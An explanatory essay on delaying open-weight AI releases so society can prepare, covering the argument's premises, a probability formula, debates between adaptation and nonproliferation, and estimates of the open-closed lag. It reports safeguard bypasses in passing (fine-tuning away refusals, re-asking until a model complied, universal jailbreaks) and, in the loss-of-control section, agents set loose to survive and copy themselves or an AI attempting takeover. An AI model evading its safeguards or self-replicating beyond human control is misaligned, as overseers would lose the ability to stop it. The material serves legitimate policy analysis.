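# Delaying the open release of capable AI models to give society time to adapt

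## What is the adaptation argument for delaying open release?

Some companies that build large AI models keep them on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as files that anyone can download. The adaptation argument is that when a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, its developer should sometimes wait before publishing it, so that the people who would have to cope with the danger can prepare. Proponents accept that the ability will eventually spread, and they usually ask for a delay of months. The argument's merit depends on how much extra time a delay really gives people and how they use it.

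### Open and closed weights

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they store what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call these models "open source", though most developers don't release the training data or code. Users can access a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a website or a paid API. The best closed models are American, while most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the Chinese models.

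A closed developer has considerable power to limit misuse because it controls the interface. It can monitor requests, block harmful ones with separate screening programs, ban accounts, fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls once it publishes the weights, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still offers some protection after release, but this safeguard is weak. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a few steps of fine-tuning (brief further training on chosen examples) can often remove it. Their account has some credibility because Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, produced the framework jointly with Concordia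 AI, a safety organisation. AISI's testers overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks without fine-tuning, by repeating the request until the model complied.

People can bypass the safeguards on closed models too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards for all kinds of harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So open and closed models may differ less in safety on the day of release than their reputations suggest. The difference grows afterwards, because only the developer of a closed model can respond to the first abuses.

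A developer cannot fully undo an open release. Deleting a model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face stops many casual users, but not a determined person, because other people will already have saved the weights or posted them elsewhere, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer also cannot force a fix onto those copies, since each user decides whether to install it. Even a restricted download can fail quickly. Meta's first Llama model appeared online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

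The owner of a closed model can publish its weights later, but nobody can close a model once its weights are published. A developer who waits too long therefore loses some months of benefit but can still correct the mistake, which is impossible after publishing too soon.

The case for delay has to count the benefits lost during those months. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. It can adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier can alter or retire the version it depends on. Open models are also cheap. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. The largest open models still need specialised hardware, so fewer people can run them than can run the small ones. Researchers need the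 weights to study what happens inside a model, and AISI's transparency team is among those who use them. Speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can train an open model to serve them.

Another argument for open release is that it reduces dependence on a handful of firms. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, argues that open weights sustain competition, prevent customers from becoming locked in to one supplier, and avoid leaving critical technology with a few providers whose failure would affect everyone. AI Frontiers' commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes the point more sharply, warning of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls. The letter's signatories also argue that defenders need models as good as the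 attackers'. This is harder for advocates of delay to answer, because a delay that also locks out defenders defeats its own purpose.

### The argument, premise by premise

Stated in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A closed model shows a dangerous ability before any open-weight model has it.
2. Open-weight models will later reach the same ability.
3. The harm that follows depends on how well society has prepared by the day the ability becomes common.
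4. Preparation takes time, and it can start before that day.
5. Nobody can undo the publication of weights.
6. So a delay of limited length can be worth its cost.

The first four premises are empirical, and some are better supported than others. Premise 5 is about as certain as any claim in the field, and the signatories of the Microsoft letter accept it even though they oppose restrictions. The conclusion is partly a value judgement, because it weighs the harm that delay would prevent against the benefits it would postpone.

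Premise 1 describes a pattern that may not always hold. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable have consistently been closed. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities, and it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known ones, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If an open-weight developer were one day the first to reach some dangerous ability, people would not have seen it in a closed model beforehand, and their only warning would be the developer's own pause before release.

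The evidence for premise 2 is fairly strong. The computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used. From such trends, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) infers that more and more developers will be able to build a model of any given ability. A faster example came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without help. In September, Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same sort. Premise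 2 is also a problem for advocates of delay, because if several developers are about to release comparable open models, one developer's restraint may add very little time.

Premise 3 is easy to accept in principle, but how much difference preparation makes is less clear. Tse and colleagues build the premise into their method, in which the same model can fall above or below their threshold for acceptable risk depending on how resilient society is when the weights are released. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against AI-enabled harms, although some of them, such as procedures for responding to a cyberattack, are mature in other settings.

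Nathan Lambert, who writes on open models, expressed this doubt in early October 2026, when he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" had the weights of Mythos Preview got out in April. If he was right, the months of preparation in between made little difference. After a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures and hacks that people named "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. Neither opinion settles whether the premise is true, because nobody could observe what would have happened if the weights had come out in April.

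Premise 4 claims that preparation can start early and that it takes time. Anthropic showed that it can start early by giving Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for this interval between knowing that an ability is coming and its becoming widely available. Preparation takes time because someone has to write a fix for each flaw, and even a published fix protects nobody until it reaches users, as Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) stress in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. It remains uncertain whether enough of this work can be done in the months available.

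Suppose a developer finishes an open-weight model on 1 March that is very good at finding flaws in common software. It withholds the weights until 1 June and meanwhile lets the makers of browsers, operating systems and home routers use the model through a closed interface. They use it to find flaws in their own code, then fix them and send out updates. On 1 June an attacker downloads the model, searches an updated browser and finds far fewer flaws than in March. A router whose owner never installed the update is as exposed as before. Any safety gained from the delay comes from the software updates, since the model itself hasn't changed.

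The plan fails if the software makers dawdle, and it also fails if attackers lay hands on a similar model in April. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a formula. Let defenders finish deploying their protection at an average rate μ per year, let capable attackers obtain a substitute model at a rate λ per year, and let the developer hold the weights for τ years. If both waiting times are random with constant rates and independent of each other, the chance that protection is in place before attackers have a substitute and before the public release is

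$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5, meaning defenders need a little under five months on average, and λ = 0.95, meaning attackers need about a year. With those values, a three-month delay succeeds about 42% of the time and a six-month delay about 60%. No delay gets beyond 72%, because attackers sometimes finish before defenders do. With slow defenders and quick attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4), even a year's delay works only 11% of the time. These inputs are assumptions, and the formula treats protection as one event when it actually arrives piecemeal. The formula still helps correct the common mistake of judging a delay by its length alone. Commey also warns, regarding premise 4, that a state or a rich criminal group may steal a model or find a foreign equivalent before an ordinary defender can get access, in which case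 withholding the model delays the defender more than the attacker. In the invented case, this happens to every small software maker that the developer left off its list.

### Three reasons for delay

A developer may hold a model back to test or repair it, to give the rest of the world time to prepare, or to keep its capabilities scarce indefinitely. Arguments about delay go wrong when people confuse these purposes.

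In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since 2019 to run further safety tests. Gizmodo quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Before releasing the model in August, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful purposes and reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Companies also delay closed models for safety work. In November 2026, Anthropic put off its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress by January does not satisfy the company. Each firm does this kind of work internally, and it would be worth doing even if nobody outside the firm used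 the delay to prepare.

When a release is delayed so that society can prepare, the model may already be finished, and the remaining work falls to software makers, hospitals, banks and governments. Anthropic, for example, said it held back the wider release of Mythos Preview, a closed model, to give defenders a head start.

Nonproliferation in the strict sense aims to keep an ability scarce. Toner attributes this aim to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to deny malicious actors access to dangerous models indefinitely. She also notes that many other people who use the word want something milder when pressed, such as delaying open releases by a year or two while defenders adapt. That is close to her own position, and people who partly agree end up quarreling because they use the same word for different policies.

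The purposes differ in what would end the delay. A delay for repair ends when a test gives the required result, and a delay for preparation ends when a condition in the outside world is met, such as a certain share of users having installed a fix. A delay for scarcity has no such condition. The adaptation argument supports only delay for preparation. It applies even to a model that has passed every test its developer can devise, because other people could still misuse it. It does not support permanent scarcity, which is unattainable according to premise 2.

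It can be hard to tell whether a release was delayed to test the model or to give society time to adapt. Z.ai brought out GLM-5.3 in August 2026 through a staged release, with access going first to selected security partners, then more broadly, and the weights coming last, once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Because that condition concerns the model, the delay looks like one for testing, though partners with early access could also have used the model to check their own systems. Evidence from a competitor suggests that the delay did little to fix the model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Those results don't show whether the delay left defenders better prepared.

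## How does adapting to a capability differ from trying to avoid it?

Avoiding a dangerous capability means trying to stop anyone from building it, or to stop it from spreading. Adapting to it means changing the rest of society so that the capability does less damage once people have it. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, AI policy researcher Jamie Bernardi compares these approaches to climate policy, where cutting emissions limits warming and flood defences limit the harm from the warming that happens anyway.

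Delaying a model's open release has elements of both approaches. It restricts the model, as avoidance does, but advocates usually justify the delay by saying that other people will adapt in the meantime. Some critics think the restriction should be permanent, while others think it draws effort away from adaptation.

### Acting before or after an ability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues break the route to harm into five steps. Someone develops an ability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. They call interventions in the first two steps "capability-modifying". For example, a company might decline to build a model, train it to refuse certain requests, or offer it only through an interface. Adaptation works on the later steps, and by definition it takes as given which abilities exist and who has them. A fall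 in attacks because fewer people have the model therefore doesn't count as adaptation.

Bernardi and colleagues use spear phishing as their running example, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. Suppose the criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Because the criminal already has the model, only adaptation can help. The company can make the attack harder by hiding its employees' names and contact details, and the state can make it riskier by prosecuting people who try it. Bernardi and colleagues call both measures avoidance.

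If the criminal sends the emails anyway, the company can defend itself by training its staff to recognise such messages, installing software that flags suspicious ones, and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files, so that fooling one employee isn't enough. If the criminal still gets in and sells the documents to a foreign state, the company and its government can try to remedy the harm. The company can mislead the buyer with false documents it planted on its servers in advance. Stolen plans are also hard to use without the know-how of the people who drew them up, so the government can reduce those people's incentives to work for the buyer.

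Bernardi and colleagues use "avoidance" to mean preventing a harmful use by someone who already has the capability, which makes it a kind of adaptation. For example, hiding a staff directory to prevent a harmful use doesn't make the model any less widespread. Avoidance in the broader sense, keeping the capability itself scarce or unbuilt, falls under what they call capability modification.

They give three reasons for not relying on capability modification alone. The growing number of developers will be hard to oversee, especially if it comes to include private individuals. Safeguards fail, and some developers leave them out. Restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A model stripped of its knowledge of viruses is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist fighting disease. They therefore propose using adaptation alongside capability modification.

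Bernardi's historical example is the car. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. Seat belts and crumple zones are changes to the product, so they resemble a developer's safeguards more than adaptation. Cars had also been killing people for decades before deaths began to fall, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Adaptation that slow would be little use against a capability that reaches the public within months.

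"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" classifies staged release as capability modification, because it intervenes in diffusion, but recommends it to AI companies because it gives society more time to adapt. The paper describes adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into effect and measuring whether they work. Staged release may also help with the first of these steps, because the developer can watch what early users do while access is limited.

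### A fixed ability gets cheaper

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a novel pathogen, that some people would try, that society is not ready, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she argues, mainly on economic grounds, against keeping models with these capabilities out of circulation indefinitely.

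Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching a level of performance that somebody has already reached gets cheaper. Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever models are best at the time, and a government can pursue it by watching the few largest computing clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage, and the number of places to watch grows each year. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a good gaming chip in a couple of years.

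She illustrates this with a hypothetical in which the quantity and purity of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keep falling. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a weapon, and inspectors would have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, which is one reason nonproliferation has been workable.

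Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the most prominent advocates of AI nonproliferation, propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make them, and the computing power used to train a model correlates at over 95% with its performance on standard tests. That correlation shows that more computing power makes a better model, but not that a given ability will keep needing as much computing power as it does now, which is what matters when the goal is to restrict a specific ability. A terrorist group doesn't need the best model available, and if someone has published suitable weights, it doesn't need to train a model at all. Toner therefore thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight processors in a basement, but promising for limiting how many organisations can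 train frontier models.

Toner's alternative is to make good use of the adaptation buffer, which people can lengthen at either end. Developers can delay an ability's spread by keeping frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. Forecasters can make the buffer start earlier by anticipating the ability sooner. Toner's example is uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. In 2025 she judged that models able to help novices create known pathogens could already be clearly foreseen, so the buffer for that ability had begun and defensive work should begin too.

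Forecasting deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about open weights. If hospitals need a year to prepare for some ability and open models will match closed ones after six months, delaying open release by six months would give hospitals enough time. Six more months of warning would too, without keeping a model from anyone. But acting on a warning means trusting a prediction, and it's easier to find money for a danger that someone has already demonstrated.

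Toner considers the objection that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the newest model can always beat attackers with an older one. She thinks using newer models for defense will work to some extent in some cases, and she counts it among the uses of the buffer. But much of the preparation she has in mind, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack, doesn't involve AI. She also admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and it would be too late to delay their release.

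### If defence cannot catch up

The case for nonproliferation depends on whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, they consider its spread debatable. They would restrict technologies that help attackers more and could cause catastrophic harm, including AI models that are expert in virology or in attacking infrastructure.

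Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a pathogen copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure, and that many viruses still have none. For infrastructure, they point to "patch lag", the time during which known flaws go unfixed. A water plant may be unable to stop for an update, its software may come from a company that no longer exists, or other equipment may depend on the old version. Some flaws therefore stay open for years or decades, and an attacker needs only one. They exempt software that is updated often, such as the Chrome browser. They warn against hoping to reverse an attacker's advantage, citing the American attempt in the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which failed despite heavy spending.

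They would restrict access in three ways:

- **Compute security** means knowing where the advanced chips are. Sellers would need licences that record each buyer and transfer, inspectors would check that the chips are where the records put them, and the chips could report their own location and switch themselves off if someone moved them.
- **Information security** means guarding model weights against terrorists and against insiders who might publish them. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to keep them from a determined superpower, and less important. Publication may be the far greater threat because it would give the weights to everyone. They suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.
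- **AI security** means safeguards on the models people can reach. These include refusal training, filters, and identity checks that would let a known virologist ask questions an anonymous customer could not.

The ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose has no expiry date. If defence can't catch up, publishing a model with a virologist's skills next year is about as dangerous as publishing it today. In their view, a delay of some months is therefore not enough, and only a lasting restriction can provide the protection that adaptation otherwise would.

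Their evidence that defence may never catch up is stronger for disease than for computers. Delays in installing software patches show that adaptation is slow, which is a reason to give power stations longer than browsers and to spend money on replacing old equipment. They don't show that no amount of time would be enough. It is more plausible that defence would stay behind against an engineered virus. But the ban on virologist models targets a fixed level of capability, and the cost of building a model at that level falls over time. The ban might at first bind only the handful of companies able to build one, but would have to bind many more a few years later.

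Attackers may have a lasting advantage, and restrictions may fail anyway. Toner argues that open-source advocates should not stop at showing that nonproliferation is draconian and ineffective, because if they are right, the danger remains and someone has to find another way to reduce it. A strong advantage for attackers makes adaptation less effective, but when restrictions fail, there will be little else to rely on.

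### Whether delay helps or distracts

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will resemble electricity or the internet more than a new species, and that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. They also use phishing as an example. Reading someone's public profile is innocent, and so is writing a persuasive email. These steps become fraud only when the attacker's own program combines them, so a model asked to write the email lacks the information to distinguish a marketing department from a thief. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud without that information.

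They recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They list the sudden release of a capable open-weight model among the shocks a resilient society should be able to absorb. Many of their proposals would help however AI develops, including protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early-warning systems, and encouraging software makers to use AI in their own defence. But they also recommend promoting competition, including through open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

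Narayanan and Kapoor think open release can itself strengthen society, so their view supports delay less than Toner's does. They also think that restricting models makes the world more fragile. If most applications depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model can affect many applications at once, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies have the best models, only their researchers can study those models closely enough to find out whether they are safe.

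In 2026 they wrote another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not themselves causing the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They treat these as matters of degree and ask for a stronger justification when more of them are present. As a cautionary example, they cite the US government's past restrictions on exporting encryption and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and the executive later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

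A compulsory delay on open weights would have the first two marks, since it would act before any harm and burden the developer instead of the attacker. It would have the third only if a government imposed it by decree. A developer who waits voluntarily isn't subject to any intervention. The restrictions that the Trump administration put on Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's latest model in 2026, and lifted at the end of June, went further. According to Lawfare, they included a worldwide ban on access to Mythos.

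Kapoor and Narayanan, though known as opponents of nonproliferation, say that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time and that restricting access might help in the short run. They think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, and conclude that the urgent task is to invest in resilience so that people are ready when the capability spreads. That conclusion is consistent with Toner's view. They differ from her mostly in emphasis and in how much they trust government. They expect that a government that starts by restricting releases for a few months will ask for more power each time a restriction stops working.

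The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading the infrastructure they would attack, and may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. The claim about money is not obvious, at least for a voluntary delay, because a developer who waits three months spends no public money. Political attention is scarcer, and a minister who has just announced a restriction may feel that the problem is solved, though a release date for the model could also prompt hospitals to act by setting a deadline.

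Kapoor and Narayanan suggest why resilience has received so little investment. It requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to change what they do, while restricting a company requires only one decision by the executive branch. They think the US federal government is bad at the larger task, which makes the quick restriction tempting. If they are right, the time gained by a delay is likely to go unused. But a policy of resilience without any delay depends on the same institutions and would give them less time.

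*Beyond the Binary* (2026) tries to combine avoidance and adaptation. It proposes tiers of openness based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, along with investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness. Governments also seem to be moving towards adaptation, at least in computer security. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as an acceptance that nobody can now confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

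Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and an enthusiast for decentralisation, has proposed the largest delay in this debate. He advocates "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as air filters, fast vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. Critics replied that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before these defences could be built, so somebody would also have to slow its development. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) found this the most compelling objection to his earlier work and answered it with two proposals.

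He would begin with legal liability, possibly extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, which would make it hard for a government to exempt its own military.

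Buterin's purpose is "to buy more time for humanity to prepare", and he thinks a year of wartime effort could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He calls both measures temporary stopgaps, since whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years. The delay is again meant to give society time to adapt, but its effects would be far broader than those of withholding one model's weights. It would affect both open and closed developers, and would mainly slow future models. He deliberately exempts consumer hardware, so people could keep using small open models at home.

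### Is the buffer just mild nonproliferation?

Toner partly concedes that adaptation and nonproliferation may overlap. She finds that many of the milder nonproliferation advocates expect AI to progress so fast that restrictions would apply only briefly. She also says that if keeping frontier models private for a while counts as nonproliferation, she supports it.

Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. In the year it appears, Toner and Hendrycks and colleagues would both want its weights kept private. Some years later, hundreds of organisations can afford to train an equivalent, and a policy of indefinite denial has to extend to all of them. Toner would stop trying to deny access at that point and rely on the vaccines, screening and disease monitoring built in the meantime. Those defences take years to build, and her policy is pointless without them, so work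 on them has to start in the early period, when the two policies forbid much the same things.

Delaying a release to adapt is harder to distinguish from trying to avoid the capability if the defences are late. Suppose a government delays a release for a year, and hospitals still aren't ready at the end of it. If the government extends the delay until they are, it could last forever, which would amount to nonproliferation. If the delay ends on the promised date, the developer releases the model while society is unprepared. Toner gives no rule for this case, but her argument implies that a single developer would achieve little by waiting much longer, because somebody else will soon match its model. That reason to stop waiting would not apply under a treaty or law that bound every developer. It is therefore fair to ask Toner to say in advance where she would stop, as Kapoor and Narayanan demand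 of advocates of restriction.

Toner's position still differs from nonproliferation in more than the length of a ban. Someone could accept all her reasoning about the buffer and never restrict a model, working only on better forecasts and faster defences. Nonproliferation succeeds if few people have the capability, while adaptation succeeds if little harm follows when many people have it. Toner would use restrictions, a nonproliferation tool, for a limited time, but she judges them by how much harm society can prevent afterwards.

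### Why loss of control is a separate matter

Toner restricts her argument to misuse, meaning harm that people do on purpose with AI. She excludes loss of control, in which AI systems themselves act against human interests and people cannot stop them. Societies have repeatedly adjusted to new technologies that gave criminals more powerful tools. She is much less confident that adjusting as we go would work for loss of control, because nobody has experience of living with machines more capable than people.

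Delaying open release helps with misuse because the people who would abuse a capability are mostly not the first to have it. But if the danger comes from the model itself, it may begin inside the company that built it, before anyone else has a copy. Waiting to publish the weights would not protect the company's own staff or computers. This danger arises at the frontier, and Toner says her argument does not apply to frontier targets.

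Not everyone draws the line where she does. Bernardi and colleagues include among their examples a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until nobody can effectively oversee the results. Their suggested adaptations include limits on automation in high-stakes work, human approval for certain decisions, and powers to remove a harmful AI from a decision-making role. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and expect infrastructure hardened against criminals to help protect against it too. Buterin similarly argues that an AI trying to take over would have to hack computers, spread disease or manipulate people, all of which d/acc is meant to make harder.

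The exclusion also fits some scenarios badly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a person who deliberately sets loose an AI agent without safeguards and tells it to survive and spread. Such attempts have so far been harmless. If a capable model ever made one dangerous, the harm would start as misuse and end as loss of control, and would depend on who could obtain the weights. A delay might then give people time to secure the data centres and bank accounts the agent would need. The adaptation argument applies to that case up to release, but it is much less reassuring about what people could do afterwards, because an agent that copies itself and changes its methods may not leave them time to adapt again.

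## How far behind closed models are open ones?

How much people can prepare depends partly on the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly fall between three and ten months, and those for hacking between four and seven. The measurements are noisy, and researchers test different abilities and measure the lag in different ways.

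### How to measure a lag

The basic method is to score an open model on a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's.

In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, on 70 short hacking tasks, covering skills such as cryptography and attacking websites, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks need only some technical background, while the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, so it lagged them by four months on these tasks.

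AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers, and its 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a little under seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

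AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long task. The headline figure also understates how far behind the other open model in the study was. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks.

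The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts the overall lag at six months.

An open model rarely has exactly the same score as a closed one, so measuring the lag requires deciding what counts as a match. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one general index. In its May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. The lag is over eight months if GPT-5 counts as the match, and five months if Gemini 3 Pro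 does. The margins of error for all three scores overlap, so the scores aren't precise enough to show which estimate is right.

Epoch accounts for noise by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treats it as having caught up. Under this lenient rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. The average lag is six months if the open model's main score must be higher.

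Epoch also averages the lag over every day in the period. If an open model matches a closed one that is four months old, and no better open model appears for two months, the lag grows to six months by the end of that time. This daily average describes well how far behind open models usually are, but the gap between release dates is a better guide to when a dangerous ability will first become downloadable.

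### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

A few estimates use other methods. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, used data from METR, an organisation that measures the longest task a model can complete half the time, in terms of how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months and says that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about

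$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long as the best open ones could. By Mozilla's estimate, the task length for open models doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would draw level within a year, but Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified one, and it can't bear that much extrapolation.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) uses different benchmarks for different periods, because developers stop caring about a benchmark once models do very well on it. For the current period, in which models work as agents on long tasks, the paper measures how long open models took to overtake Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

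| Published | Measure | Lag (months) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general index, 2023–2025 | 3.5 | 90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index, January–May 2026 | 4 | 6 with the stricter rule |
| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 | Developers can train for them |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 | Poor hosting of open models may inflate it |
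| July 2026 | AISI, hacking | 4–7 | Few simulated networks |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks | 4.8 and 6 | Two pairs of models |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, METR task lengths | 4.4 | Simplified calculation |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, furniture assembly | About 7 | One narrow test |
| October 2026 | Barry, hacking index | 6–7 | Depends on the date counted from |

Epoch AI's own figures suggest that its headline estimate of four months is somewhat low. The gap between open and closed models on its general index averaged 8 points from January to May 2026, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch also reports that the best score on that index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points are worth about seven months of progress, which is much closer to the result under the stricter rule.

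Barry's estimate for hacking may be somewhat high for this purpose. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, describe the best open model, GLM-5.3, as level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. If Epoch counted back from October, the lag between release dates was only four or five months, close to AISI's figure and to the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of GLM-5.3.

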